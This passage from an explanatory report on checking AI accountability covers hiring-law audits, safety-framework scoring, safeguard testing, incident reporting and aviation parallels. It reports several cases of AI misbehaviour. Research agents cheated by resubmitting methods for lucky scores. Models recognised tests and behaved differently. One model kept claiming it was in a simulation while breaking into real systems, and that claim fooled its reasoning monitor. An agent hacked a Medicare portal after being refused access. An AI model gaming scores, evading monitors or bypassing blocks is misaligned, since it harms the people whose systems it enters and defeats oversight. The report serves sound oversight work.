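The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to make sure complaints reach the right staff, to track annual audits and to ask employers for demonstrations of their software. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found. It cited limited resources and said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of resources may well be real, but the second argument is weak because the department turned down the work that would have produced such evidence.

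### Enforcement since the audit

The department has since gained money and staff under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450. In September 2026 Levine announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. This should give the department more of the expertise that the Comptroller's staff found it wasn't using. The department has also warned companies against using algorithms in ways that harm workers.

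Its most prominent case so far has concerned delivery workers' pay. In September 2026, DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million and build a monitoring system through which workers can send details of their trips directly to the department. This is a promising way to check compliance because the evidence comes from the people affected, who know which trips they made and what they earned. It would be harder to use for hiring software, since rejected applicants don't know how the software scored them or anyone else.

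Lawsuits could add another check, but Local Law 144 gives job seekers no right to sue. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) describes a bill Mamdani announced in October 2026 that would let individuals sue over a wide range of unlawful business practices. Whether it would help with hiring software depends on how the final text treats job applicants.

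Other states have chosen different duties. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to notify people about AI tools used in employment decisions but doesn't require bias audits, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating. That rule addresses the harm more directly than an audit requirement does, but someone still has to collect the data that would reveal discrimination.

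### Scoring what AI companies promise

The same problem is harder with AI companies' safety frameworks, because outsiders can seldom see whether a company follows its own. They can still read a framework and judge whether it is specific enough to check.

Researchers at SaferAI, whose risk and control indicators are described in the previous section, did this for 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria covering how the company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on each criterion would score 54%.

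That last figure is the most useful because it counters the objection that better commitments are impractical, since at least one competitor has already written down each of them. The room for improvement varies by area. On governance, which includes audits and board oversight, combining the best existing practices would give 75%, compared with a median of 20%. On risk analysis, it would give only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risks may still need to be invented.

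Companies did especially badly on stating how much risk they will accept. All 12 scored below 25%, often because they used words such as "severe" without defining them. Many also wrote that they "may consider" steps as serious as pausing development. Outsiders cannot catch a company breaking such a promise, because a company that briefly considers a pause and then continues has kept it. This resembles null compliance in New York, where employers decide for themselves whether the law applies.

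The scores are based on companies' documents, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge may not match what the companies do. They looked for the presence of a commitment rather than its quality, and scoring involved subjective judgement. A company with careful engineers and a thin document could be safer than one that ignores its thorough document. They also scored the frameworks against SaferAI's own ideal, and some people worked on both the ideal and the scoring. A company that manages risk well by a different method would lose marks. However, the researchers published their quotations and reasoning for all 780 scores, so others can dispute specific judgements.

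Wang and colleagues (2025) instead scored companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023. These disclosures are somewhat better evidence of what companies do than the commitments themselves. But a company that keeps a commitment without disclosing it gets no credit, and companies sometimes have good reason not to disclose. Describing in detail how a model is protected against theft would help thieves, so a low security score could mean either that protection is poor or that the company is sensibly withholding details.

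The same limit applies to ratings of governments. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, propose scoring countries on the content of their AI policies and on whether institutions have the means to implement them. They state that the scores cover policy on paper and don't estimate enforcement or outcomes. Local Law 144 looks good on paper, with strengths including a binding duty, a named enforcer and daily fines. People discovered its problems only when they looked for the audits and called the complaints line.

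### Checks on frontier developers

California's SB 53 turns some of these promises into legal duties. It requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

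A law that holds companies to their own frameworks may lead them to write vaguer ones, because the state can enforce a promise to pause development at a stated test score much more easily than a promise to take "appropriate" action. Companies would then comply fully with frameworks that require less of them, and some had already weakened their commitments. To prevent this, the state would have to set minimum requirements for what a framework contains, as well as check that companies follow it.

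*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies know most about their own models, so the law leaves it to them to design their protections and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The report presents the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and says California still needs to strengthen the bodies that do this checking. Until it does, the state will mostly be taking companies' claims on trust.

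California has also passed laws on AI auditors, and Illinois, which has a law similar to SB 53, will require annual audits from 2028. If auditors only check whether a company followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework can pass. The public would learn much more if auditors also judged whether the protections are adequate, but that would require agreed standards, most of which don't exist yet.

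In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models by signing a code of practice, which commits them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The EU has also sent information requests to more than 30 companies. Requests are more useful than published documents because the regulator chooses the questions and can ask every company the same ones. If one developer can describe how often its staff override a safeguard and another can't, the regulator learns something about both. But the companies still write the answers, so the regulator needs some way to check a sample of them, such as inspecting records or interviewing the engineers.

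### When the audited company pays the auditor

In New York, the employer or the software vendor typically chooses and pays the auditor. The city's rules exclude auditors who work for or have a financial interest in either company, or who helped develop the tool. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. The rules also don't remove the most obvious conflict of interest. The law requires a new audit every year, and an auditor who reports bad results may not be hired for the next one.

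By picking the data or the version of a model that gives the best ratios, an auditor can please a client without lying, a risk that Gerchick and colleagues describe as "discrimination-hacking". New York's rules leave room for this because they let employers limit the period or region that the data cover, as long as the summary explains the limit. Auditors may also report false data. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution that found this among both regulated firms and the outside auditors who checked them.

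One remedy is for the regulator to assign auditors and pay them from a levy on the industry, so that an auditor's next job no longer depends on pleasing the client. The regulator could also repeat a random sample of audits and bar auditors whose results the repeat audits don't confirm. The Comptroller's second look at the 32 companies shows how much a repeat check can find, even without access to the software.

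Secrecy needs a separate fix, because a client can withhold even an honest auditor's report. If auditors had to file every result directly with the regulator, employers could no longer publish only the good ones. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central repository, a standard format and the preservation of old audits, which would also have saved them hundreds of hours. However, employers that expect a bad result may decide not to commission an audit, or may claim that the law doesn't cover them. A filing requirement therefore works best when the regulator can also find out who is using the software.

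These remedies will be harder to apply to the most advanced AI models, because few people have the skills to audit them and the companies want to hire the same people. Of those who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California Office of Emergency Services. These moves are not improper, and a regulator gains from hiring people who know the subject. But an auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient with it, whoever pays for the audit. A ban on moving to an audited company for a year or two would reduce this temptation, but would also make it harder to recruit auditors.

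Regulators also have their own interests. A department that has found one problem in 32 companies has little reason to look for others it missed, and New York City's department declined to investigate most of the problems it might have missed. The Comptroller's staff, who called the complaints line, work for the state, not the city, so they had no earlier finding of their own to defend.

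## Testing whether a safeguard works

A developer can fully follow its own safety framework and still run a filter that stops hardly anyone. Someone has to attack a safeguard to find out whether it works. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, does this regularly, and in February 2025 it published advice for developers on doing the same.

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent, lists the safeguards it plans to use, gathers evidence that they are strong enough, and plans how to reassess them. It then decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify relying on them. The steps cover protection against misuse by users but not against theft of the model.

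### Stating what the safeguard must prevent

Many usage policies prohibit users from using the model for cyberattacks. This rule applies to users, so testing a safeguard can't show whether they follow it. AISI recommends rewriting the rule as a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. The requirement should also specify which kinds of attackers the safeguards are meant to stop, since a filter that stops amateurs may not stop experts.

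If the developer has set a KCI threshold, that threshold determines how much the safeguard has to stop. Writing the requirement down before testing keeps the developer from deciding afterwards that successful attacks were out of scope.

AISI's second step sorts safeguards into three groups. System safeguards, such as refusal training, keep a user from getting harmful output. Access safeguards keep dangerous people from using the system at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. Developers usually stack several safeguards, which Bengio and colleagues call "defence-in-depth". If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 1%. But two filters trained on the same examples may miss nearly the same attacks, in which case the second adds little. Testers should therefore attack the whole stack as well as each safeguard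 separately.

### Comparing the system with and without the safeguard

Suppose testers send 200 dangerous requests to a model with a filter, and it gives harmful answers to 10. The developer could report that 95% of the requests failed. But if the same model without the filter answers only 20, because it doesn't know enough to answer the rest, the filter stopped only half of the harmful answers. This distinction matters more with each new model, since a more knowledgeable one might answer 150 of the 200 without the filter, and the filter would then have to block far more answers.

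The comparison should also cover how good the answers are. Some attacks get past a safeguard but impair the model so much that its answers are useless. AISI checks for this by comparing the answers with those of a similarly capable model that has no safeguards. Even a fluent answer may not add much to the risk, because it can be wrong or too technical for a novice to use.

### What the safeguard wrongly blocks, and what it costs

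Most people who ask about viruses are students, nurses or worried parents, so a filter meant to stop dangerous requests can block far more harmless ones. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and a filter stops 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. Each day it stops 95 dangerous requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, or more than 500 harmless requests for each dangerous one. No team of investigators could read 50,000 flagged conversations a day, even though 0.5% looks small in a test report.

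If the developer makes the filter more lenient, it might wrongly block only 5,000 requests but stop 80 dangerous ones instead of 95. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the extra 15 let through would do, which the test can't show. But the test results should include both figures at several settings.

A filter also uses computing power and staff time, slows answers, and can obstruct legitimate work. According to AISI, safeguards may be easier to build against misuse that has few legitimate counterparts. A filter against cyberattacks is harder to get right, because people who defend networks ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

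### Testing again after each change

A test result applies to one configuration of one system. El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that small differences in prompt formatting can shift a model's scores considerably. For agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a web browser), the configuration also includes the tools and files the agent can reach. An agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average score is high.

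El Filali and Bedar compare retesting to the checks programmers run after every edit to make sure nothing has broken. In these checks, the change in the score matters more than the score itself. If a filter stopped 97% of a fixed set of attacks last month and stops 85% after an update to the model, something has gone wrong, whatever score counts as good enough. A fixed set becomes less useful as developers train against it, so testers need new attacks as well.

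AISI asks developers to reassess their safeguards regularly, even if they have changed nothing themselves, because some changes happen outside the company, such as attackers finding a new technique. AISI had already argued in 2024 that repeated tests let governments revise their own response as capabilities and safeguards change.

### What a clean result proves

Testers sometimes try to break a safeguard and never succeed. Suppose they make *n* independent attempts and all of them fail. If the safeguard's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

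$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. After 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If people then use the system 10 million times in the same way, the result is still compatible with up to 30,000 failures. Testers would need about three million clean trials to support a claim of less than one failure per million uses, and even that rate may be too high for catastrophic misuse.

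The bound is the highest failure rate the safeguard could have without the testers having been unusually lucky to see no failures. It is not an estimate of the actual rate, since a perfect safeguard would also produce no failures. One failure in 1,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

Many tests contain fewer independent trials than they seem to. If a tester writes 20 attacks and has a program rephrase each one 50 times, the total is 1,000 prompts, but a filter that recognises one version will probably recognise the other 49. In the extreme case where all 50 versions succeed or fail together, the test has only 20 independent trials, and the upper bound is 14% instead of 0.3%.

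Repeating a test until it comes out well can make a poor safeguard look effective. If a poor safeguard has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck, it has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten runs. A developer should therefore record every run, including the ones it later decides were faulty.

### Attackers who learn

The 3/*n* rule works for a component that fails at random, such as a valve. But attackers watch what the safeguard refuses and adjust their requests, so their later attempts are more likely to succeed than their first.

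Attackers can also repeat a success. Suppose a random request has a one in 100,000 chance of hitting a safeguard's only weakness. Testers who send 1,000 random requests will almost certainly miss it, and the safeguard will seem excellent. But an attacker who finds the weakness can use it every time and tell others about it. For that group, the failure rate rises from 0.001% to nearly 100%. Random trials, however many, can't predict when this will happen, because that depends on how hard people look for the weakness. In one public competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, participants produced more than 60,000 successful attacks.

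Testers need to behave like attackers. In red-teaming, skilled people try to defeat the safeguard by any means they can think of, changing their approach as they go. AISI recommends having outsiders either do the red-teaming or check the developer's own evidence. If the red team fails to defeat the safeguard, that is weak evidence that it works unless the testers report how many people tried, how skilled they were, what they knew about the safeguard and how long they had.

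### Expert hours as an indicator

If every safeguard can eventually be defeated, a useful test measures how much work that takes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) uses the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's testers found one in every system they examined, but the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two leading systems released six months apart. AISI expects a novice to need far longer.

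The expert time needed to break a safeguard can rise even while every system still fails the test, so it shows progress that a pass-or-fail result would hide. It also suits a requirement to stop particular kinds of attacker. Seven hours of expert work may be enough to deter someone acting on impulse, though not a well-funded group.

But two systems are too few to show a trend, and biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI found much less progress against other kinds of misuse and for some other companies' systems. Open-weight models were about as quick to break as the least defended commercial ones. More capable models weren't reliably better protected either. In data from a public competition, a model's general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each company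 put into its defences.

How much an expert can do in an hour can also change. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert can get more done in seven hours when a program does part of the work. Testers who want to compare models across years would have to repeat the old measurements with the new tools, or at least report which tools they used. Experts also get faster with practice, which can make a new safeguard look weaker than it is.

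### Testing fixes that AI systems invent

Some safeguards aim to change how the model itself behaves, for instance to stop it deceiving users. Training can improve a model's score on the developer's own benchmark without improving its behaviour, so the developer can wrongly conclude that the safeguard works. An experiment at Anthropic shows how to guard against this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small open-weight models and built on whatever worked.

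For each kind of misbehaviour, the agents tried to improve the scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

The researchers combined the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean, which multiplies the three shares and takes the cube root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. This discourages an agent from neglecting the hardest benchmark. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

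The agents never saw the benchmark questions, and the researchers kept one further benchmark hidden from them. The top method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer a neutral test. They therefore ran a final check with Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods also did better than no training in almost every case on Petri, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvement did not generalise when agents optimised for a single benchmark instead of several.

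The methods reduced the problem but did not fully solve it. According to Anthropic's own summary, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Chen and colleagues add that they checked only a few capabilities and did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

The comparison with human researchers needs more caution. Twenty-eight researchers, averaging two and a half years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven kinds of misbehaviour. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of about three points, the winner would score about eight points above its true value.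 For this reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for humans to refine.

On deception, Anthropic's chart shows that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%. But the human figure is an average across six researchers, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human method.

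A monitoring program, also running on Claude, found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the researchers note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### Models that recognise tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on training intended to stop models from misbehaving covertly. After the training, OpenAI's o3 misbehaved covertly far less often in tests. But models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

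Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it believes are real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, testers see misbehaviour in 8% of all tests. If training raises recognition to 80% and changes nothing else, they see it in 2%. The measured rate has fallen by three quarters, but the model behaves exactly as before with real users. In a real experiment, the training may well have improved the behaviour too, but testers can't tell from the measured rate alone how much of the drop is genuine.

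Testers can limit their analysis to runs in which the model gives no sign of recognising the test. That helps, but models' written reasoning is not always complete. Testers can also vary how realistic the situation looks and see whether the behaviour changes, or reject fixes that make a model better at spotting tests, as Chen and colleagues did in their experiments with larger models. Making tests realistic is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sealed test environments had worked out the institute's name, despite countermeasures.

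A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. When Anthropic replayed parts of the exercise with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

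Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no solution within the permitted area. The company has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. This result is hard to apply to the real world because the newer models did harm only after stating that the situation was a simulation, which this time it was.

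### Other reasons why results don't carry over

The exercises ran without the filters that Anthropic puts on its public models, so the company checked afterwards whether various safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. One set of filters would have blocked all three, but by the formula above, its failure rate could still be as high as 63%. Another safeguard, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims about a simulation persuaded the monitor too. A test with a model that reasons honestly would not have revealed that weakness.

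The users and tools in a test can also differ from those in real use. If a company tests a chatbot and then gives it a browser and a payment card, it has a new system, which can take wrong actions as well as give wrong answers. Testers may also give a model too little time. AISI has shown that agents can do more when testers raise the limit on computing power, so a safeguard that seems adequate in a test with a low limit may not be adequate when the model is used with a higher one.

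Other safeguards can fail when someone modifies the model. In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight models for designing proteins, whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The removal worked and left other abilities largely intact, but the protection did not necessarily survive further training by a user. Tests of a model that anyone can download therefore have to include trying to restore the dangerous abilities through further training.

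### Safety cases that indicators can overturn

The last of AISI's five steps is to judge whether all this evidence is enough. A developer can set out this judgement in a safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe within a particular training or deployment context. The developer states a claim, the premises it depends on and the evidence for each, rather than listing test results. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) gives an example for safeguards against misuse. OpenAI has proposed requiring safety cases before training continues.

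A safety case can go out of date without anyone noticing. To catch this, the developer can attach an indicator to each premise, along with a value at which the premise no longer holds. The table gives an invented example for the claim that a model won't help a novice build a biological weapon.

| Premise | Indicator | What forces a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, the model gives novices only limited help | Novices' success on laboratory tasks with the unprotected model | Success rate more than 10 points above that of novices using only the internet |
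| Breaking the safeguards takes more skill than a novice has | Hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak | Fewer than 20 hours, or any working jailbreak in public |
| The developer notices persistent attackers and bans them | Share of red-team accounts that it detects within a day | Below 90% |
| The tested system is the one in use | Changes to the model, its filters or its tools | Any change since the last test |

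The first premise concerns the hazard, so its indicator is a KRI. The second and third concern the protections, so their indicators are KCIs. AISI has also published a template for "inability" arguments, which hold that a system is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability. Such a case depends entirely on the first premise, and a more capable model can overturn it even if every safeguard still works.

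The developer also has to say in advance what it will do while it revises the case. If a jailbreak becomes public, the argument for keeping the model available no longer holds, and a new one may take weeks. The developer could switch off the affected function for new accounts until it has fixed the safeguard and tested it again. Without such a plan, it would keep selling the model based on an argument it no longer accepts.

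Indicators can only track assumptions that someone has written down. Anthropic's exercises relied on the assumption that the models had no internet access, which a simple count of outgoing connections could have disproved on the first day. AISI recommends showing the argument to outside reviewers, who may spot an assumption that the developer takes for granted.

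## Learning from incidents and near misses

Incidents like the break-ins during Anthropic's exercises expose weaknesses that testers overlooked. Learning from them is a repeating process. Someone detects an event and reports it to people who can act on it. They investigate and correct the cause, then monitor the correction in case it doesn't work or creates a new problem.

The loop can break at any step. In October 1974, a United Airlines flight had an incident that foreshadowed a fatal crash, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, but the airline shared the lesson only with its own staff. The warning never reached the crew of TWA Flight 514, which flew into a mountain that December on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington. All 92 people on board died, as Hooey (2021) recounts in *Aviation Safety Reporting System*.

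Near misses are more common than crashes, and the crew can usually explain afterwards what confused them. But a near miss often leaves no trace, so investigators may never hear of it unless the people involved report it.

### Confidential reports to NASA

In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American airline regulator, set up a programme to collect such accounts. After six months it had received none, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the reports could not go to the agency itself. A pilot who admitted a mistake to the FAA would have given evidence to the body that could suspend her licence.

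The solution was to send the reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976, with FAA funding. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all submit reports.

The FAA also gives pilots a reason to report. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA will not fine her or suspend her licence, even if it learns of the violation some other way. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, and a pilot loses it if the FAA has found her in violation during the previous five years. NASA sends back a dated strip from the top of the form, which she can use to prove that she reported in time, and then deletes her name from its records.

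Two analysts read each report within five working days. They may phone with questions before they remove the reporter's identifying details. If the report describes a continuing hazard, they alert an organisation that can fix it. By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. Many of the other reports go into a public database, where researchers can look for patterns.

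One alert in 2023 concerned confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the markings met the standards, but that it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge so pilots wouldn't mistake the area for one in use. NASA, which can't order repairs, counts this as a success, and it probably was one. But the airport's promise doesn't show that pilots stopped making the mistake. To find out, someone would have to check whether reports about that spot continued.

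### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

The FAA and the airline industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997 to decide which hazards to tackle first. CAST ranks types of accident by "fatality risk", measured in planeloads. An accident that kills everyone on board counts as one planeload, and one that kills half counts as 0.5. In CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023), 65 accidents add up to 13.9 planeloads. Ranking by number of accidents would put too much weight on frequent accidents that kill few people.

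CAST then develops measures that airlines adopt voluntarily. They had adopted more than 100 by 2018, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018). FAA inspectors ask whether each airline has considered the risks that CAST identified, and can increase surveillance of an airline that hasn't. To monitor the results, the FAA and the industry pool safety data from operators that account for 99% of American airline flights.

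The FAA describes how voluntary reports exposed a problem with a system that warns pilots when they fly too close to the ground. Airlines had installed the system, and it helped to nearly eliminate a major type of crash. But the reports showed that it sometimes sounded when the aircraft was in no danger, and pilots were starting to take the warnings less seriously. Analysts worked out which conditions set off these false alarms, CAST developed two measures to reduce them, and reports of false alarms fell.

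The reports revealed a problem that a count of crashes would have missed. But pilots may also have grown tired of reporting false alarms, which weakens the evidence that the correction worked. Data recorded automatically in flight would settle the question.

### How much of the 83% fall is due to CAST

The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The FAA attributes this to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". The federal road safety agency, NHTSA (2016), describes the fall in the same words. Neither agency says how much each cause contributed. CAST's supporters sometimes quote the figure without mentioning the other causes.

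Flying was already becoming safer. Werfelman (2024) reports on a study which found that, worldwide, a passenger's risk of death had fallen by about half in each decade for five decades. The Flight Safety Foundation gives the study's figures as one death per 1.3 million passengers boarding in 1988–1997, one per 2.7 million in 1998–2007 and one per 7.9 million in 2008–2017. The risk fell by 52% from the first period to the second, and by 66% from the second to the third. If the American risk would have fallen by between 52% and 66% anyway, factors particular to the United States, including CAST, account for 17 to 31 of the 83 percentage points. This split is rough because the worldwide trend includes American flights, and so some of CAST's own effect.

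The choice of years matters too. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9* lists 380 deaths on American carriers in 1996, one in 1998, 531 in 2001, none in 2002 and three in 2008. Someone who compared only 1998 and 2008 would conclude that deaths had tripled. CAST's risk measure is steadier than a count of deaths, but a few crashes still dominate it.

The effort also began after an unusually bad period, and the years after a very bad one are usually better even if nobody does anything. Two commissions recommended in 1997 that the industry cut its accident rate by 80% within ten years, according to the GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress. AVweb's *Some Say FAA Safety Goals Achieved* notes that one of them set this goal soon after two major crashes, TWA Flight 800 and ValuJet Flight 592.

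American airlines clearly became safer. They had 71 fatal accidents from 1983 to 2000 and 23 from 2001 to 2017, according to accident investigators' figures reported by the Flight Safety Foundation. CAST very likely contributed, since it aimed its measures at the kinds of crash that then became rare. But the false alarms are better evidence than the 83% figure that CAST's method works, because in that case the analysts knew what they had changed and could watch the problem the change was meant to fix.

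### Why raw counts mislead

Suppose AI systems cause 100 harms of some kind in a year, and people report 20% of them. A new law then halves the harms to 50 and also makes reporting easier, so that people report 40%. The count of reports is 20 in both years:

$$100 \times 0.20 = 20 \qquad\qquad 50 \times 0.40 = 20$$

An official who saw only the count would conclude that the law had achieved nothing. If reporting had risen to 60%, the count would have gone up to 30, and the law would have seemed to make things worse. The count would also stay at 20 if harms doubled to 200 and the share reported fell to 10%, so the official would miss the increase in harm.

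Counts of reported incidents are especially easy to misread when a law requires companies to report them, because a law that works will raise the share reported. A rise in reports during the law's first year is therefore almost no evidence about safety.

To correct for this, investigators need to estimate what share of harms is reported. They can do so by comparing two independent sources, as ecologists do when they estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose the official reports for the second year list 20 harms, and researchers search a sample of that year's company logs and find 25, ten of which are also in the official reports. The official reports then contain 10/25, or 40%, of the harms the researchers found. If they also contain 40% of all harms, the total is 20 / 0.4 = 50.

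The method fails if the sources aren't independent. If both depend on the same news stories, they will mostly contain the same harms. If 20 of the 25 were in both sources, the estimate would be only 25 harms in total, and the official reports would seem 80% complete.

Counts of reports are also hard to interpret without a denominator. Reports to NASA fell by 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, and had almost recovered by 2023. The pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet in 2020, so the obvious explanation is that there were fewer flights to report on. To judge whether flying had become safer, an analyst would need at least the number of reports per flight.

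For AI, only the developers know most of the usage figures needed to calculate incident rates. If incidents involving agents triple while companies run ten times as many agents, the rate per agent falls by 70%. The developer can fairly claim that its safeguards have improved, although the public suffers three times as many incidents. A regulator needs both the number of agents and the number of incidents, because the rate per agent helps it judge the safeguards and the total helps it judge the danger.

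### Databases that depend on the news

The best-known public sources on AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Members of the public submit events to the database, usually with news stories as evidence, and editors review them. The OECD's monitor uses software to find incidents in news articles. Both help people learn what kinds of things go wrong, and researchers can look up past cases before they design a test.

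Incident databases built from news reports are poor guides to how often things go wrong. Journalists write more about famous companies, and about harms that are new or easy to explain. A fake video of a politician will make the news, but a job applicant's rejection by faulty hiring software probably won't. When journalists lose interest in a type of incident, the count can fall even if the harm continues. Databases are also more likely to miss harms in countries with fewer reporters, or harms reported in languages that the collectors don't read.

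News of AI incidents can lag far behind the events, as it did at OpenAI in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company began to search its old records for other misbehaviour. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations around the world of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A chart of news stories would show a rise in incidents that autumn, even though some had happened months earlier and the rise was partly due to the company searching harder. A database that records both the date of an event and the date of its discovery would avoid some of this confusion.

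### The Medicare portal

One incident OpenAI found in this search was a breach of a website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked an agent to research spending on medicines. When a government website blocked its access to some data, the agent hacked into an old portal for Medicare statistics and copied public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

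The timeline is unusually precise because a minister released emails and text messages to parliament in November. The dates in the table come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and are in eastern Australian time. It was still 18 June in the United States when the breach began.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
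| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Staff at Services Australia see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Services Australia takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 19 September | 92 |

OpenAI did not know that anything had happened for almost two thirds of the 83 days before the email. Another 29 days passed between the internal record and the email. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. This is a common reason for delay, but while OpenAI investigated, the hole in the portal stayed open to anyone else who found it.

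The Australian side also lost time. OpenAI wrote to a public address for reporting security weaknesses, which staff checked once a day. The agency took four more days to confirm the weakness and close the portal. It rated the incident as low impact, which was reasonable for a leak of aggregate statistics. But the agency based the rating on the data, and it also matters that an AI agent hacked a government site after being refused access. When a minister's adviser asked on 19 September whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, its security chief said no, and offered to do so the following week.

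### What the inquiry has learned

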